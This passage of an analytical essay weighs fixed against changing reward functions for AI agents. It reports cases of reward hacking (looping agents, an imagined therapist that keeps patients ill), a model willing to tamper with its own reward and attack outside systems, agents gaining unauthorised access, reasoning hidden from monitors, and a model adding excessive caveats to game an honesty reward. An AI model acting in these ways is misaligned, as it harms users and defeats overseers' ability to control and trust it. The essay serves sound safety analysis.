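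They point to a 2018 Atari experiment as a likely case. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to use a ladder to get a key. The learned reward was high when it climbed the ladder, and the trained agent stayed on the top rung. They also imagine an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients normally practise resisting a compulsion for longer and longer, but the therapist might keep asking for one-minute attempts, because a cured patient would stop coming and bring no more reward.

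However, their proof covers only the three-state example, and they expect their definition to be too strict for real systems. The result therefore shows that a nearly correct reward can be dangerous, but not how often this will happen. It also applies to any learned reward with this error, including one that developers freeze before training the agent.

### Goals that drift and goals that stop fitting

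Herd and colleagues described another trade-off. If an agent can acquire new goals by association, as people learn to value money because of what it buys, its goals may change in ways nobody intended. They call this motivation drift. Developers could prevent it by hard-wiring the goals, but the agent's concepts would still change as it learned about the world. The same goal could then apply to different things, which they call representation drift.

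For example, designers might give an agent the goal of making diamonds, defined as a certain arrangement of carbon atoms. If the agent later comes to describe the world in terms of quarks, it may no longer know what counts as a diamond. Human happiness is much harder to define. An agent might begin by making people happy in ordinary ways and later conclude that drugging them fits the goal better. An agent with LeCun's hard-wired cost could similarly misread any part of it that depended on learned concepts.

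Flexible goals can better survive the loss of the beliefs that first supported them. Herd and colleagues give the example of a Christian who helps the poor for religious reasons, loses their faith and goes on helping. They suggest that helping has become rewarding in itself. The same mechanism could preserve a bad goal, and it increases the risk of wireheading in an agent that can edit itself. They do not claim that either fixed or flexible goals are clearly safer.

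The essay *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* finds a similar trade-off in an agent whose reward function stays fixed but whose desires are learned. The longer the agent's desires adapt to the reward function, the better they fit that function's loopholes. If developers stop this learning early, the agent keeps desires based on vague concepts such as "human flourishing", which may change meaning in unfamiliar situations. Developers who keep the reward function fixed therefore still have to decide how long the agent's desires should keep changing.

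The essay suggests that selective updating may help, on the grounds that people learn compassion mainly when others are present and do not unlearn it when nobody is there to see the harm they do. A commenter on the essay argues that language models can already apply moral ideas sensibly to fairly unfamiliar cases. According to the essay, this is probably a weak test, because internet text contains a lot of science fiction and people's reactions to it. It is still uncertain how well a model's concepts hold up in situations that no text describes.

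### Why fixing the reward is not enough

Developers who write rewards by hand can also mistake means for ends. Marklund and colleagues cite a boat-racing agent that earned points for hitting targets along the course and learned to circle through the same targets without finishing a lap. Another agent, rewarded for steering a bicycle closer to its destination, rode around the destination indefinitely. Armstrong and colleagues describe reward design as a cycle in which users find an exploit, add a requirement and try again. They argue for learning the reward from people because feedback can correct it when the agent finds an exploit.

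Agents also hack fixed reward functions. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a test in which the company deliberately trained a model on 80 real training environments with flaws that allowed cheating. In simulations, the resulting model was willing to tamper with its own reward function and attack systems outside its test environment. The same model before this training and several publicly available models did not misbehave as much. Anthropic attributes the difference to reward hacking during training and does not suggest that a changing reward function was responsible. Freezing a flawed reward function would therefore leave this cause of tampering in place.

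New data can correct a learned reward only if the data are independent enough of the agent. Training in which a model rewards itself can collapse when the model's own mistakes become its training signal. People can supply better information, but Marklund and colleagues expect that in the therapist example, a developer who fixed one mistaken subgoal might find the agent pursuing another.

Developers can avoid much of the rigging problem and still correct the reward by changing it only between training runs. After each run, they examine what the agent did, revise the reward model and train again, perhaps from an earlier version of the agent. The drawback is that they cannot correct the reward as soon as the agent finds a new exploit. An agent that knew about the schedule could also behave well during one run to influence the next reward. But it would have fewer opportunities to do so than with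 continuous updates, and developers would have time to test each revision. For most purposes, the dangers of online learning are therefore a better argument for controlled updates than for a handwritten reward that never changes.

### Who would gain from a changing reward

If a changing reward function makes an assistant more useful, the developer who adopts it gets most of the commercial benefit. Users gain too, but some of the harm may fall on people who never chose the product. Developers will usually correct faults that drive customers away, but they have less reason to correct the imagined therapist's fault, since a patient who never recovers may keep paying.

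For comparison, Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future...*, reported that OpenAI had used looped Transformers in part of its Astra model. This design passes information through the same block of a network several times without writing out each step as text. Studies have found that it can match a standard design with 50 to 90 per cent less computing power, but it can also hide reasoning that people could otherwise read. OpenAI researchers replied that they had limited its use to keep the model's reasoning readable. Some critics worried less about Astra than about competitors who might copy the method and take it further.

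Developers may therefore accept a component whose effect on safety is disputed if it saves enough money and they think they can control the risk. A changing reward function might be easier to give up, because no experiment has found a saving of that size from learning a reward function online in a frontier model, and developers can often use a better value function, a pretrained policy or a fixed grader instead. If the gain is small, even a moderate increase in testing costs could outweigh it. Developers would face much more pressure to adopt a changing reward function if the gain were large and competitors could also obtain it.

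### The training pauses of 2026

In August 2026, two leading developers showed they would give up some progress, at least temporarily. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face the month before, and early tests suggested that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI used the time to improve monitoring and isolate its training systems, and said the new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". It estimated that monitoring used roughly 20 per cent as much computing as the inference being monitored.

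Anthropic paused its higher-risk reinforcement-learning environments for several weeks after its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests. The company told Axios that the pauses gave it time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen the isolation of its test systems (*Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions*, 2026).

Both companies paused because of security failures and dangerous capabilities, not because of reward learning as such, and both intended to continue reinforcement learning with better safeguards. Fortune (2026) reported that other research and product work at OpenAI continued during its pause, and OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that the company had restarted its large training run on 28 August. OpenAI's planned improvements included better reward models, so it was not moving away from learned rewards.

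These August pauses are good evidence that developers will accept delays after a serious, visible incident when they have specific repairs to make. They are weaker evidence about whether a developer would permanently give up a useful method because of a harm that had not yet happened. Anthropic had also withdrawn an earlier commitment to pause training if a model's capabilities outgrew the company's ability to control them, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). In its August statement, Anthropic called for a verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development across the industry, which would reduce the competitive disadvantage of holding back.

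Anthropic's work earlier in the year bears more directly on changing rewards. In February, it discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had started addressing notes to a "reviewer" even in tasks that did not mention one, and it added excessive caveats to exploit a reward for honesty. In April, the company froze changes to its production training environments for about a month because it was creating environments faster than it could check them. It flagged more than 10 per cent of them for problems such as reward hacking and broken tasks, and reused those only after repairing them.

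A reward function is easier to check when it stays fixed. If it changed with every update, reviewers might approve one version and the agent would then train on another. To undo a bad stretch of training, developers would have to restore both the reward function and the agent, and work out which went wrong first. Developers who already struggle to vet their reward functions have a practical reason to change them in stages, whatever they think about more distant risks.
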